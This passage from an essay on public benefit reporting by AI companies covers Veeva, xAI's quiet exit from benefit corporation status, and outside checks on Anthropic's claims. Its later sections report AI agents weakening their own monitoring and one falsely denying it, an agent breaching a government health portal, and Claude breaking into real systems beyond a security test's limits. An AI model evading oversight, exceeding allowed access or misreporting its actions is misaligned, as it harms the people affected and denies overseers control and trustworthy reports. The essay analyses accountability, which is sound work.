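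Veeva also switched its SiteVault figure from sites to users, so the 2025 number can't be compared with the earlier ones. In 2023, it reported an outcome for some customers, who had cut the time needed to build a trial database from 12 weeks to six or less. In the two later reports, it claimed faster builds without giving a number. By August 2026, the board had replaced the clinical trials objective with a broader one that no longer mentions patients and is about making "the critical functions of life sciences" faster, cheaper and more effective.

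Veeva is better at reporting activities and totals than at judging them. It describes the progress it lists as "representative", so the company chooses which facts to include each year. The 2023 and 2024 reports mention outside standards for environmental management and carbon emissions, but none of the three reports applies an outside standard to the public benefit or mentions an outside audit of the progress figures. Apart from the 2024 admission about jobs, the reports also don't state plainly how well Veeva met each objective. Delaware requires the company to report the board's standards and assess its success, but readers have to infer much of both.

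Even so, an AI developer could easily adopt several of Veeva's practices. The simplest is to publish a report every year in a predictable place. Veeva includes its benefit report in its proxy statement, the document that listed companies send stockholders before the annual meeting. Anthropic could now do the same, and a private company could post a report on its website. Keeping old reports online is just as important, because readers can see what happened to Veeva's employment target only by comparing three years of reports.

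Describing particular decisions is also useful. In 2023, Veeva explained how it had balanced customers' interests against shareholders' when it introduced an annual price increase. It set the increase at 4%, well below inflation, and gave long notice. Veeva picks decisions that reflect well on it, but customers can still dispute its account. An AI developer could describe a release that it delayed for a safety test, what the delay cost, and who made the decision.

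Veeva's objective on non-compete agreements is also a good model for goals that depend on lawmakers. The company can't end the practice by itself, and so far it can report mainly activities, such as testimony in Ohio and a $250,000 grant for research and advocacy. But the objective has a 2030 deadline, when anyone will be able to check whether American employers still use the agreements. The second pillar in Anthropic's Public Benefit Report, on safety rules backed by law, has no deadline.

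The usage figures are harder to copy. Veeva's public benefit is close to what it sells. If its software makes trials more efficient, each additional trial that uses it is some evidence of progress and also brings in more revenue. The same reasoning works badly for Inflection. Someone who talks to Pi for three hours a day might be less lonely as a result, or might be seeing less of their friends, and the total hours would be the same either way.

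Apollo has a different problem, because its success would consist largely of disasters that didn't happen. It can easily count the models it tests, but that count doesn't show whether anyone is safer. If its clients allowed it, Apollo could instead report how often developers changed or delayed a model because of its findings. Goodfire could plant a flaw in a model and test whether engineers who use its tools find the flaw sooner than engineers who don't.

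## How did xAI give up benefit corporation status unnoticed?

Anthropic and OpenAI are Delaware companies, so they may keep their stockholder statements private. xAI incorporated in Nevada, where a benefit corporation must post its benefit reports online. It was a benefit corporation for about a year, then became an ordinary company again. The press reported the change more than 15 months later, and reporters found no sign that xAI had ever published a benefit report.

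| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 9, 2023 | X.AI Corp. incorporates in Nevada as an ordinary for-profit company |
| April 2023 | It becomes a benefit corporation |
| April 29, 2024 | Its first benefit report falls due, if its fiscal year follows the calendar |
| By May 9, 2024 | It ends its benefit corporation status |
| November 14, 2024 | It joins Elon Musk's federal lawsuit against OpenAI as "a Nevada benefit corporation" |
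| April 9, 2025 | OpenAI repeats the description in its counterclaims |
| May 22, 2025 | xAI repeats it in a new version of the complaint |
| August 25, 2025 | CNBC reports that the status has ended |
| February 2, 2026 | SpaceX acquires xAI's parent company |
| May 6, 2026 | Musk announces that xAI will dissolve as a separate company |

### The evidence for the dates

Nevada's online business portal, SilverFlume, lists the documents each company has filed. SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023) for xAI, printed on the evening of April 14, 2023, shows only the original articles, which were ordinary for-profit ones, and a routine initial list. If xAI became a benefit corporation that April, as the Future of Life Institute records, it probably filed the amendment in the second half of the month.

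The first press report, The Information's *Musk's xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation* (2023), came near the end of the year and cites a filing from late November. That filing was probably a later document that repeated the company's purpose, but it could mean that the status began seven months later than the Institute thinks. The Institute credits its dates to Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), one of the two groups behind Not For Private Gain, and links to copies of company documents.

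The evidence for the exact end date is weaker. The Institute gives only the month, May 2024. The May 9 date comes from TipRanks, an investing website that summarized CNBC's article and wrote that xAI had ended the status "by" that day. Together, the two accounts put the change between May 1 and May 9.

### What xAI and OpenAI told the court

Musk first sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI's Other Leaders*. He later dropped that case and sued in federal court, where xAI joined him as a plaintiff in November. xAI's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, called the company a Nevada benefit corporation on the title page of its *Verified First Amended Complaint* (2024). He used the phrase "public benefit corporation" twice in the text, once to introduce xAI's reasons for suing, which were to keep the market competitive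 and to see AI developed safely "for all stakeholders and society at large".

Musk signed a statement, under penalty of perjury, that the facts in the complaint were true to the best of his knowledge, which he based partly on his position as xAI's chief executive. The wording allows for an honest mistake, and a lawyer could easily have copied the description from an older document. Still, few people were better placed than Musk to catch the error. The error probably made little difference to xAI's legal claims, which are largely about competition. For example, xAI accused OpenAI of getting investors to promise not to fund its rivals, and whether that is lawful doesn't depend on whether xAI is a benefit corporation.

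The defendants had a strong reason to check. In its counterclaims, OpenAI (2025) accused Musk of "pretending to represent the public" while trying to hobble a competitor. Its lawyers had also looked into his earlier use of the same corporate form, alleging that in September 2017 he had his wealth manager register a Delaware PBC as a possible for-profit version of OpenAI. News that xAI had dropped its own public benefit would have strengthened their argument. Yet they described xAI as "a public benefit corporation formed under the laws of Nevada", exactly as Toberoff had, so they almost certainly didn't know about the change.

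Toberoff again called xAI a Nevada benefit corporation on the title page of xAI's *Second Amended Complaint* (2025), more than a year after the status ended. CNBC reported the change three months later, and MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* quotes CNBC as saying that "even his attorney appeared to be unaware of the change". MediaPost's summary gives no reason for the change and no response from xAI, Musk or Toberoff.

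Musk had a chance to discuss xAI's legal form when the case went to trial in April 2026. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, got him to confirm that xAI is a for-profit business, but the local news site Piedmont Exedra doesn't mention the lapsed status in its account of that day's testimony. Musk's answer would have been the same in 2023, because a benefit corporation is also a for-profit company. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that he had testified the day before that OpenAI couldn't be safe because it sought to make a profit. That reasoning would also apply to xAI, whether or not it was a benefit corporation.

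Dropping benefit corporation status is a much smaller step than the one Musk accused OpenAI of taking. xAI was never a charity. It had no tax exemption or donors, and its investors always expected a return. The change ended xAI's legal duty to consider interests other than those of its investors and to report on them.

### How a Nevada company ends the status

Under the Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 78B*, a benefit corporation becomes an ordinary company by deleting from its articles the statement that it is a benefit corporation. Holders of at least two-thirds of the shares in every class or series, including those that normally have no vote, must approve the change. The company's articles can set a higher threshold. The company files the amended articles with Nevada's secretary of state, and chapter 78B, including its reporting rules, then no longer applies to it.

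Chapter 78B does not require the company to tell anyone else. It can give up the status without a public announcement, a notice on its website, a waiting period, an explanation or a final report on its last months as a benefit corporation. Shareholders will normally hear of the change because they vote on it. Their share certificates are supposed to state "This entity is a benefit corporation", but the chapter has no rule about replacing the certificates once that is no longer true.

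Shareholders get more protection when a company becomes a benefit corporation than when it stops being one. A shareholder who objects to an ordinary company taking on the status can make it buy back their shares at market value. The statute's section on ending the status gives no such right to a shareholder who invested because of the public benefit.

The two-thirds vote is harder to win than the simple majority that Delaware now requires, but it protects the public only if enough shareholders want to keep the status. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Jumps on the Bandwagon of Rich Startups 'Benefiting Humanity'* relayed a report that investors in X, Musk's social media company, would own 25% of xAI. Even if all of them had objected, they couldn't have blocked the change unless they held more than a third of some class of stock. How xAI's shareholders voted isn't public.

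### Did a benefit report ever fall due?

The 120 days start at the end of the company's fiscal year. If xAI's first fiscal year ended on December 31, 2023, the report was due on April 29, 2024, two to ten days before its benefit corporation status ended. Chapter 78B has no exception for a first or partial year, so xAI would have owed a report even if it had become a benefit corporation only in November, although it would have had little to describe.

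The deadline depends on xAI's fiscal year, which does not appear in the 2023 printout or the court papers. The calendar year is the most common choice. If the fiscal year ended on January 31, 2024, however, the deadline would have been May 30, and if it ended on March 31, the deadline would have been July 29. In either case, xAI would have given up its status before anything was due. SpaceX's accounts now include xAI's past results, so they may be the best public source for xAI's fiscal year.

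The April 2023 printout from the Nevada portal gives xAI's "Annual Report Due Date" as March 31, 2024. This date is for a routine state filing, not the benefit report, because the portal already showed it when xAI was still registered as an ordinary company. Someone who saw xAI make that filing on time could easily have concluded that the company had reported on its public benefit.

xAI could also have relied on the rule that lets a company send the benefit report with another annual report. If it had planned to send its shareholders an annual financial report in June 2024, it could argue that the benefit report wasn't due until then. That reading would make the 120-day limit nearly meaningless for a company that reports late, so a court might well reject it, but the wording allows the argument.

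xAI has a better defense for not posting a report online, because the duty to post has no deadline of its own. Even if xAI owed its shareholders a report on April 29, a few days' delay in putting it on the website would have been hard to call a breach. After the amendment, the duty to post no longer applied. The public may therefore never have had a right to see a report by any particular day, even on the assumptions least favorable to xAI. Chapter 78B doesn't address whether a company that leaves with a report overdue still owes it.

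According to MediaPost, xAI "failed to deliver annual reports" on its social and environmental effects. At most one report could have been due, however. There is also better evidence, as of August 2025, that xAI published no report than that it wrote none. It may have sent one privately to its shareholders, which a reporter checking its website wouldn't see.

The timing only loosely supports the idea that xAI gave up the status to avoid reporting. If that was the aim, xAI would have done better to amend its articles in early April, before the likely deadline, because leaving afterwards doesn't clearly cancel a report that is already late. Leaving did spare xAI every later report, but it also removed the directors' duty to consider other interests, and either could have been the reason. xAI may also have simply wanted a more ordinary charter before raising money.

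The report for 2024 would have been the more revealing one. A benefit corporation with a calendar fiscal year would have owed it to shareholders by April 30, 2025, including an assessment of the company's environmental performance. MediaPost, again relying on CNBC, writes that a month after dropping the status, xAI began running dozens of natural gas turbines to power its Memphis data center, and that promised pollution controls weren't in place by August 2025. University of Tennessee researchers reported that the turbines had made the area's air pollution worse, according to TipRanks. The civil rights group NAACP sued xAI, alleging that it violated the Clean Air Act. Keeping the status might not have stopped the turbines, because Nevada only requires a benefit corporation's directors to consider the environment, and xAI's might have done so and gone ahead.

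### Why nobody publicized the missing report

Journalists knew about the reporting duty from the start. The Decoder wrote that xAI would have to publish an annual report on its public impact, and Gizmodo observed that outsiders apparently couldn't hold the company to its promise. But it seems nobody looked for the report the following spring.

The best explanation is that no regulator was checking. Companies don't file their benefit reports with any state office, so no Nevada official was tracking whether xAI's was missing, whereas tax agencies and the SEC usually respond when a filing is late. An outsider trying to check would have had to work out the report's due date without knowing xAI's fiscal year.

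xAI's small number of stockholders probably mattered too. Only they had a right to receive the report, and investors in a private company seldom gain by complaining publicly about its reporting. If xAI did send them a report, they had no reason to complain.

There was also very little time to notice a missing report. If the deadline was based on the calendar year, a reporter who checked the day after it and then asked xAI for an explanation might have been told that the company was no longer a benefit corporation. By mid-May, the change of status was a more interesting story than the missing report, and it explains why there are no reports for later years.

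### Why nobody publicized the change of status

The lack of a regulator explains less here, because xAI had to file the change with the state. The filing was public from May 2024, and anyone could view filing histories on SilverFlume. Earlier, someone had printed xAI's page 36 days after the company was formed, and The Information had reported on the November 2023 filing within weeks. But xAI was new then, and its legal form was news. Reporters who had already called it a benefit corporation had little reason to check again.

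The Grunin Center found no comprehensive list of Nevada benefit corporations, so no one could have noticed xAI dropping off one. To discover the change, a person had to suspect something about xAI in particular and open its filings.

From November 2024, xAI itself was wrongly claiming to be a benefit corporation in a federal complaint verified by its chief executive. A journalist checking its legal form could have found the complaint, and most people would accept it as good evidence. The defendants and the court also had it. Musk's lawyers had named California's attorney general as a party too, though he doesn't oversee Nevada charters. The complaint may be the strongest explanation for why the change went unnoticed in later months, but it can't explain the first six.

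Even specialists missed the change. After xAI raised money at a valuation of $50 billion, the law firm Farrell Fritz asked in *From Algorithms to Altruism* whether investors had "overlooked" the company's benefit corporation structure. xAI had already given up that structure, and its investors may have known, since investors normally read a company's charter before buying in. Farrell Fritz also listed late or missing benefit reports among the risks of being a benefit corporation, but didn't ask whether xAI had published one. In May 2025, a report on OpenAI carried by Fortune (2025) still treated xAI as a benefit corporation.

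The subject of that report fits the idea that OpenAI's restructuring drew attention away from xAI. The restructuring was the larger story, involving a charity's assets and two attorneys general, and xAI usually came up only as Musk's other company. The attention on OpenAI probably delayed the discovery of xAI's change at first, but it also helps explain how the change was discovered. LASST was campaigning on OpenAI's restructuring, so it had lawyers who understood benefit corporations and a reason to ask how Musk's own AI company was organized.

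Unlike everyone else, the shareholders had been entitled to vote on the amendment, so they had every opportunity to know about it. But they also had the least reason to publicize it, since the change freed the directors to put shareholders' returns first.

### How much one case proves

A single case can't show how often benefit corporations drop the status or fail to issue their reports. xAI may be unusual, and we can't compare it with companies whose departures no one ever noticed. The case also doesn't establish that xAI meant to hide the change. It filed the amendment where the law required and wasn't legally required to announce it.

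The case shows that even a prominent company's public filings can go unexamined. xAI was worth tens of billions of dollars, belonged to one of the most closely watched businessmen in the world, and was suing a rival that could afford two large law firms. The trade press had explained its reporting duty. None of this exposed the change, which anyone could have found in the state's records. A smaller AI company, with no lawsuit and no famous owner, could probably give up the status and still be called a benefit corporation for longer.

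xAI's case is less relevant to companies listed on a stock exchange, which must report charter changes to the SEC. Anthropic could still give up its PBC status with enough votes, but not unnoticed for 15 months. OpenAI Group is private for now, but the attorneys general have more say over its structure than anyone outside xAI had over xAI's. The closest comparisons are private companies such as Goodfire and Inflection AI.

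In an article on the governance of AI start-ups, the law scholars Fan and Nguyen set out to assess the long-term viability of the models at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, all of which they link to concerns about AI safety. xAI's benefit corporation status lasted at most about 13 months, but people writing about the company still described it as a benefit corporation for more than a year after that. Researchers would have learned more from reading the company's current articles than from analyzing the original ones.

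### xAI under SpaceX

xAI acquired X in March 2025, and according to TipRanks the combined company did not take up benefit corporation status again. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, then bought the combined company, X.AI Holdings Corp., with effect from February 2, 2026, as SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1* (2026) records. Reuters' *The sale of xAI comes with tax, financial and legal benefits* (2026) describes a structure that kept xAI as a wholly owned subsidiary, partly to protect SpaceX from xAI's legal liabilities.

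The separation didn't last, and Grok now comes from a unit of SpaceX. Xinhua's *Musk says xAI to no longer operate as separate company* (2026) quotes Musk announcing on May 6 that there would "just be SpaceXAI, the AI products from SpaceX". Later that year, dev.ua's *Elon Musk liquidated xAI and created SpaceXAI* (2026) reported that xAI had ceased to exist as a legal entity.

If xAI had still been a benefit corporation, Nevada law would have required a two-thirds vote for any merger that ended the status. That requirement would have mattered before February 2026, while xAI's parent had outside investors. Once SpaceX owned all of xAI, it could have ended the status on its own. SpaceX would also have been the only shareholder entitled to receive the benefit report, so the public could have seen one only on the website.

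xAI's Nevada commitment can't have passed to SpaceX, because it had ended about 21 months before the purchase. SpaceX would have had to make a commitment of its own. On the cover of its prospectus it calls itself simply "a Texas corporation", with no mention of a public benefit. Any binding promise would have to be in its certificate of formation, the Texas equivalent of a charter. Musk's shares let him elect a majority of SpaceX's board, so without such a promise, whether the maker of Grok reports on its benefit to the public is largely up to him.

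## Can outsiders check whether the reported benefits are real?

xAI seems to have published no benefit report at all. Anthropic has published one, so its readers have a different problem: working out how much of it is true, and how much of the good it describes they should credit to Anthropic. Outsiders have gathered evidence on two of the company's claims, that its models pose a low risk of catastrophe and that Claude is very good at finding dangerous flaws in software. They mostly agree with Anthropic on both, but for reasons that earn the company less credit than the bare claims suggest.

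### Why benefit is harder to measure than profit

Ortutay expects public benefit to be much harder to measure than profit, especially at AI companies, whose leaders have presented AI as the answer to problems as different as cancer and slow economic growth. Public benefit has no unit and no common rules, whereas companies measure profit in dollars, under accounting rules they didn't write, and an outside auditor signs off on the result.

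In Stavros Gadinis's Twitter example, the directors had an estimate of the company's worth but no such figure for the harm Musk might do as its owner. If Twitter had been a public benefit corporation and its directors had refused his offer, then reported that they had balanced money and the public good correctly, outsiders could not have shown otherwise.

A board that is free to choose its own measures can mislead readers without intending to. Sarah Kreps told Ortutay that people in the Silicon Valley bubble "really think that what they're doing is for the good of humanity". A board that sincerely believes in its product will tend to pick measures on which the product does well, and an auditor who checked the arithmetic would find no error.

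Even with better measures, some benefits would be hard to check. A protein that Claude designs in 2026 may not help a patient until the 2030s, if it ever does. Companies also share the credit for most benefits with others. Suppose that Marrowby AI, a medical charity and a health ministry all work in the same clinics, and each correctly reports that wrong diagnoses there fell by 1,000. A reader who adds the three figures would get 3,000, three times the actual decline.

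Harms are the easiest thing to leave out of a benefit report. Kreps points out that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models have become more careful with dangerous questions, and asks whether the companies will rethink those limits as they compete with open Chinese models that will probably answer anything. A company that loosened its limits might gain users, which it could report as wider access to AI. Victims of any resulting attacks might never learn that a chatbot had helped the attacker.

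### METR on the claim that risk is low

Anthropic's first pillar, on solving the technical problems of AI safety, is too broad to test as it stands. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the narrower risk that the company's models could cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers didn't intend (misalignment). It rates that risk as low. The February rating was "very low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

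The risk report is easier to dispute than a verdict like "significant progress". Anthropic divides its case on misalignment into eight main claims, some of them split into smaller ones, so a critic can dispute one and accept the rest. One claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic also lists ways it might be wrong. For instance, models may recognize tests more often than it believes, which would make good behavior in tests weaker evidence.

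METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities and behavior, reviewed one section of Anthropic's risk report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work "relatively lightweight". They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contains material left out of the public version. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it. It cut nothing, and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions in response to its comments.

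Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk being low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or the training meant to make Claude behave well. Anthropic could therefore truthfully report a low risk for 2026 without having solved any of the problems in the first pillar, and the risk could rise in 2027 just because the models had become more capable.

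Jurkovic and colleagues also seriously doubted the argument itself. They judged the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This last point is the most worrying for ordinary readers, because someone who read the public version carefully and believed it would have overestimated the monitoring.

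METR has reached similarly mixed verdicts on a second danger, that AI will take over AI research and speed it up beyond anyone's control. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

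For the November work, METR had far more access, including extensive data that Anthropic has never published. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely, along with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

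Anthropic's reason for withholding the details is fair, since publishing them could speed up the race that METR is worried about. The reviewers had seen one document in October and published everything they wanted to. They had seen much more by November, but most of what persuaded them is secret, so a reader who accepts the November findings is trusting METR instead of Anthropic.

That is a real improvement, but METR isn't completely independent of Anthropic. It needs the company's cooperation to get this kind of access, and it recruits from the same small field. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) announced a move from that team to METR. People like Benton know where to look, which probably matters more than the independence lost by hiring them. Financial auditors also depend on their clients for access and fees, but they work under professional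 rules and legal liability that AI evaluators mostly don't have yet.

### Epoch AI on the flaws that Claude finds

In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, collected the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind Project Glasswing. The paper can't confirm that defenders found 33,000 serious flaws with Claude, because it came out in June, four months before the foreword to the Public Benefit Report, but it helps with the harder question of how much Claude added.

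The review treats finding a weakness in software and writing an exploit, a working attack that uses the weakness, as separate skills. For exploits, Epoch AI combined about 15 tests into a single index and compared each model's score with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

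The British government's AI Security Institute had also reported a "step up over previous frontier models" in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Epoch AI used the Institute's results in its index, so the two findings are not fully independent. Another of the tests behind the jump was Anthropic's own, and Anthropic reported the results. Outside reviewers of AI often have to rely on results from others because running every test themselves would be expensive and they may not have access to the model.

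No good test existed for the other skill, finding flaws, which is the one mentioned in the foreword. Epoch AI instead counted the serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organizations in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system, which assigns a number to each known software flaw. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026, when Mythos Preview came out, and 262% above it in May.

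The spike fits Anthropic's claim, but Project Glasswing also came with up to $100 million in free use of the model. If a city triples its number of restaurant inspectors, it will find more dirty kitchens even if the new inspectors are no better than the old ones. Epoch AI couldn't separate the two explanations, and the reports from users that it collected point in both directions:

- Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, thought Mythos Preview was as good as elite security researchers, though it didn't find any wholly new kinds of flaw.
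- Palo Alto Networks, a security company, got what it considered a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. It credited the leading models in general, including OpenAI's.
- AISLE, a startup, claimed that even some small open models could recognize several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased.
- The maintainers of curl, a widely used and very heavily checked piece of software, got one minor flaw and four false alarms. Their lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos was any better at this than earlier tools.

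Curl was a hard test and probably not a typical one, because other AI tools had already searched its code. AISLE's claim is weaker than it sounds, because recognizing a flaw can be much easier than finding it among millions of lines of code. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview is very good at finding flaws but that earlier models were too. Mythos Preview probably improves on them by raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws are serious. That is a smaller achievement than the foreword might suggest, but it is useful because experts spend a lot of time checking false alarms.

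The total of 33,000 is therefore believable, but Claude's share of the credit is uncertain. Anthropic may deserve some credit even if its model was no better at finding flaws than a rival's, because it paid for much of the searching. A public benefit charter doesn't require the benefit to come from clever technology. Giving away $100 million of a service for defending software does something for the public, and the size of that gift is easier to verify than the number of attacks it prevented.

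Writing exploits, the skill outsiders have confirmed most clearly, is also the one attackers want. Epoch AI expects that if models like Mythos became widely available, software makers would have to fix flaws much faster to avoid a large increase in successful attacks. A full account of the benefit would subtract that danger from the value of the flaws found.

Anthropic could make its figure much easier to check by publishing the CVE numbers once fixes are available. Anyone could then count the flaws, see how serious they were and look up how long the fixes took.

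### The critics' case and Dario Amodei's defense

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a short attack on the company. The statement accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and of using "safety branding" to attract investors, staff and the public. It also alleges that Anthropic has "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation", and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

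*AISN #86*, the Center's newsletter, reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by November 24 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They include Nobel and Turing Award winners, AI safety researchers, and accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible (Constantin, 2026, *'Not a safe AI company'*, on the accelerationists). The long list is good evidence that the worry is widespread. But most signers have no special access to Anthropic, and distinction in another field, such as a Fields Medal in mathematics, doesn't help them judge how well a company monitors its models.

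Several of the charges are matters of fact, and the two sides barely disagree on some of them. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that this broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions, while Amodei defends it as necessary for flexibility. The charge that Anthropic did this "quietly" is harder to accept, because the new policy was public and Mowshowitz was writing detailed posts about it that week.

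The charge of racing also has a factual basis. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's S-1 presents self-improving AI as the core of its business plan, without which the company would lose to its rivals. Nathan Calvin's complaints, which Amodei answered in October, include $500 billion of deals for computing power and the fact that Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. In Mowshowitz's summary of the exchange, Amodei doesn't dispute those numbers and calls such things ordinary business.

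Anthropic's lobbying record is mixed. It publicly opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and later endorsed SB 53. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, calls SB 53 far weaker, while Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. Both accounts can be true, since a stronger SB 53 might still have been weaker than SB 1047. Outsiders can rarely tell from public documents whether the lobbying was "self-serving", because that depends on motives.

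Amodei's main defense is that Anthropic has made safety choices that cost it money, and that these "far outweigh" the items on Calvin's list. He cites its work on SB 53, its refusal to sell to Chinese companies, and its strict filters against biological weapons. Mowshowitz's summary also includes the delayed release of Mythos and a dispute with the Department of War. This defense directly addresses Kreps's view that the real test comes when the public benefit is expensive. Mowshowitz accepts that the choices were costly, but he thinks other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them, which would make those choices weaker evidence of its priorities.

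Cost is also a poor measure of benefit. It can show that Anthropic is sincere, but an expensive policy may achieve little. For example, the cost of Anthropic's biological filters does not show how much misuse they prevent. Amodei says that Anthropic has blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons, which would be a real benefit if the attempts were serious. But Anthropic has also disclosed that the filters were off for its contractors' conversations for eleven months before it noticed.

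Mowshowitz replies to the first pillar in a part of *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* headed "The Technical Problems of AI Safety Are Not Solved". Anthropic would presumably agree with that heading, but they disagree about whether the company's methods can solve the problems. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic looks great if the problems mainly call for care and excellent operations, and that things look grim for everyone if they are much harder than that. Whether the methods will work is a factual question, but nobody can answer it yet.

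The remaining dispute is about what counts as a benefit, and better data wouldn't settle it. Amodei sees Anthropic's position at the frontier as its way of raising standards across the industry, while the people who signed the statement see that position as the harm. If Anthropic's board reported that its models were three months ahead of its rivals', it could call the lead progress, and a critic could cite it as proof of recklessness.

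The word "safe" causes a similar problem because it can mean safer than competitors or safe enough. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a C+, the highest overall grade of nine AI companies, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. The Institute's chair, Max Tegmark, and its president, Anthony Aguirre, both signed the statement in November. Their signatures are consistent with the grade, since a company can rank first even when none does well enough. Mowshowitz says much the same about Anthropic.

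People who have worked inside the companies have seen things that outsiders can't, but their accounts don't settle whether the benefits are real. Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, who spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September and said both companies cared more about beating competitors than about safety. Benton takes a similar view but blames competition for pushing every leading company to invest too little in safety. These are judgments about priorities, and other employees with the same access have stayed.

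### What the safety disclosures get right

The same companies publish other information that is easier to check because it concerns particular dangers and events. A useful disclosure has a deadline, so readers know when it is late. It also states a specific fact that the company must report, and someone outside the company can read it and object. Few of the documents in the table meet all three conditions.

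| Disclosure | Deadline | Fact to report | Outside reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware stockholder statement | Every two years | Results under the board's own standards | None required, apart from stockholders |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Report | Yearly, by the company's own promise | No fixed list | The public, with comments by the trustees |
| Anthropic's risk reports | About every six months so far | A risk rating for each type of threat | METR for some sections; the public, with redactions |
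| OpenAI's reports on its agents | None known | What an agent did wrong | The public |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days for an incident | Critical safety incidents; a safety framework | The state for incidents; the public for the framework |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours for an incident | Critical safety incidents; a safety framework | The state for incidents; the public for the framework |
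| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Yearly audit, starting in 2028 | The results of an audit | An independent auditor |

The state laws are the strictest. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains that New York's reporting rules cover developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and that a first violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors there will have a legal role, unlike METR, which depends on agreements with the companies.

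Deadlines matter because companies can be slow to disclose problems without them. OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its AI agents by October 16, 2026, but most dated from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). One agent broke into an Australian government health portal in June, and the government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Whether a state deadline would apply to such a break-in depends on how the law defines a critical safety incident, which leaves some room for interpretation.

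Still, OpenAI's reports include unflattering facts. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems monitoring them. One agent then falsely denied doing so, and OpenAI admitted that it had no satisfying explanation.

Preparing for outside review can expose errors in a company's disclosures, as it did at Anthropic in 2026. In July, after searching about 141,000 records of Claude's work, the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of records that contained a fourth incident. Staff noticed the gap only while gathering material to send to METR, the outside reviewer. Anthropic then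 searched roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

In a fifth case, an outsider had the evidence before Anthropic did. On August 4 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of a security test and affected real people and organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that this happened in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic had blamed a misconfiguration for connecting Claude to the internet in the other four cases. Here the testers had connected it deliberately, so the incident is stronger evidence about the model's own behavior.

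The risk reports also contain more bad news than the foreword to the Public Benefit Report. The August disclosures listed in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* include a case of unmonitored, unrestricted AI agents with access to sensitive resources, and another in which Anthropic trained a production model directly on misaligned behavior. The August report also has a part on the benefits of Anthropic's operating at the frontier. Although it is 186 pages long, it is a better starting point for a reader who wants the good and the bad in one document.

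Safety disclosures still cannot replace benefit reports. The three state laws concern danger, and a company could comply with all of them without benefiting anyone. Incident counts are also easy to misread. OpenAI published 19 cases, and a competitor that published none might look safer only because it did not search for them. A board that measured public benefit by "fewer incidents" would give managers a reason to search less carefully.

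A board could make its reported benefits easier to check by choosing facts that someone outside the company already records. For the first pillar, Anthropic could report how long it took to notify the people affected by each incident, and those people could confirm the timing. For its other pillars, it could ask organizations that use Claude to publish their own figures. The World Health Organization's Africa office, for example, could publish how long each Ebola report took to produce before and after it started using Claude.

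## Who can force a company to report?

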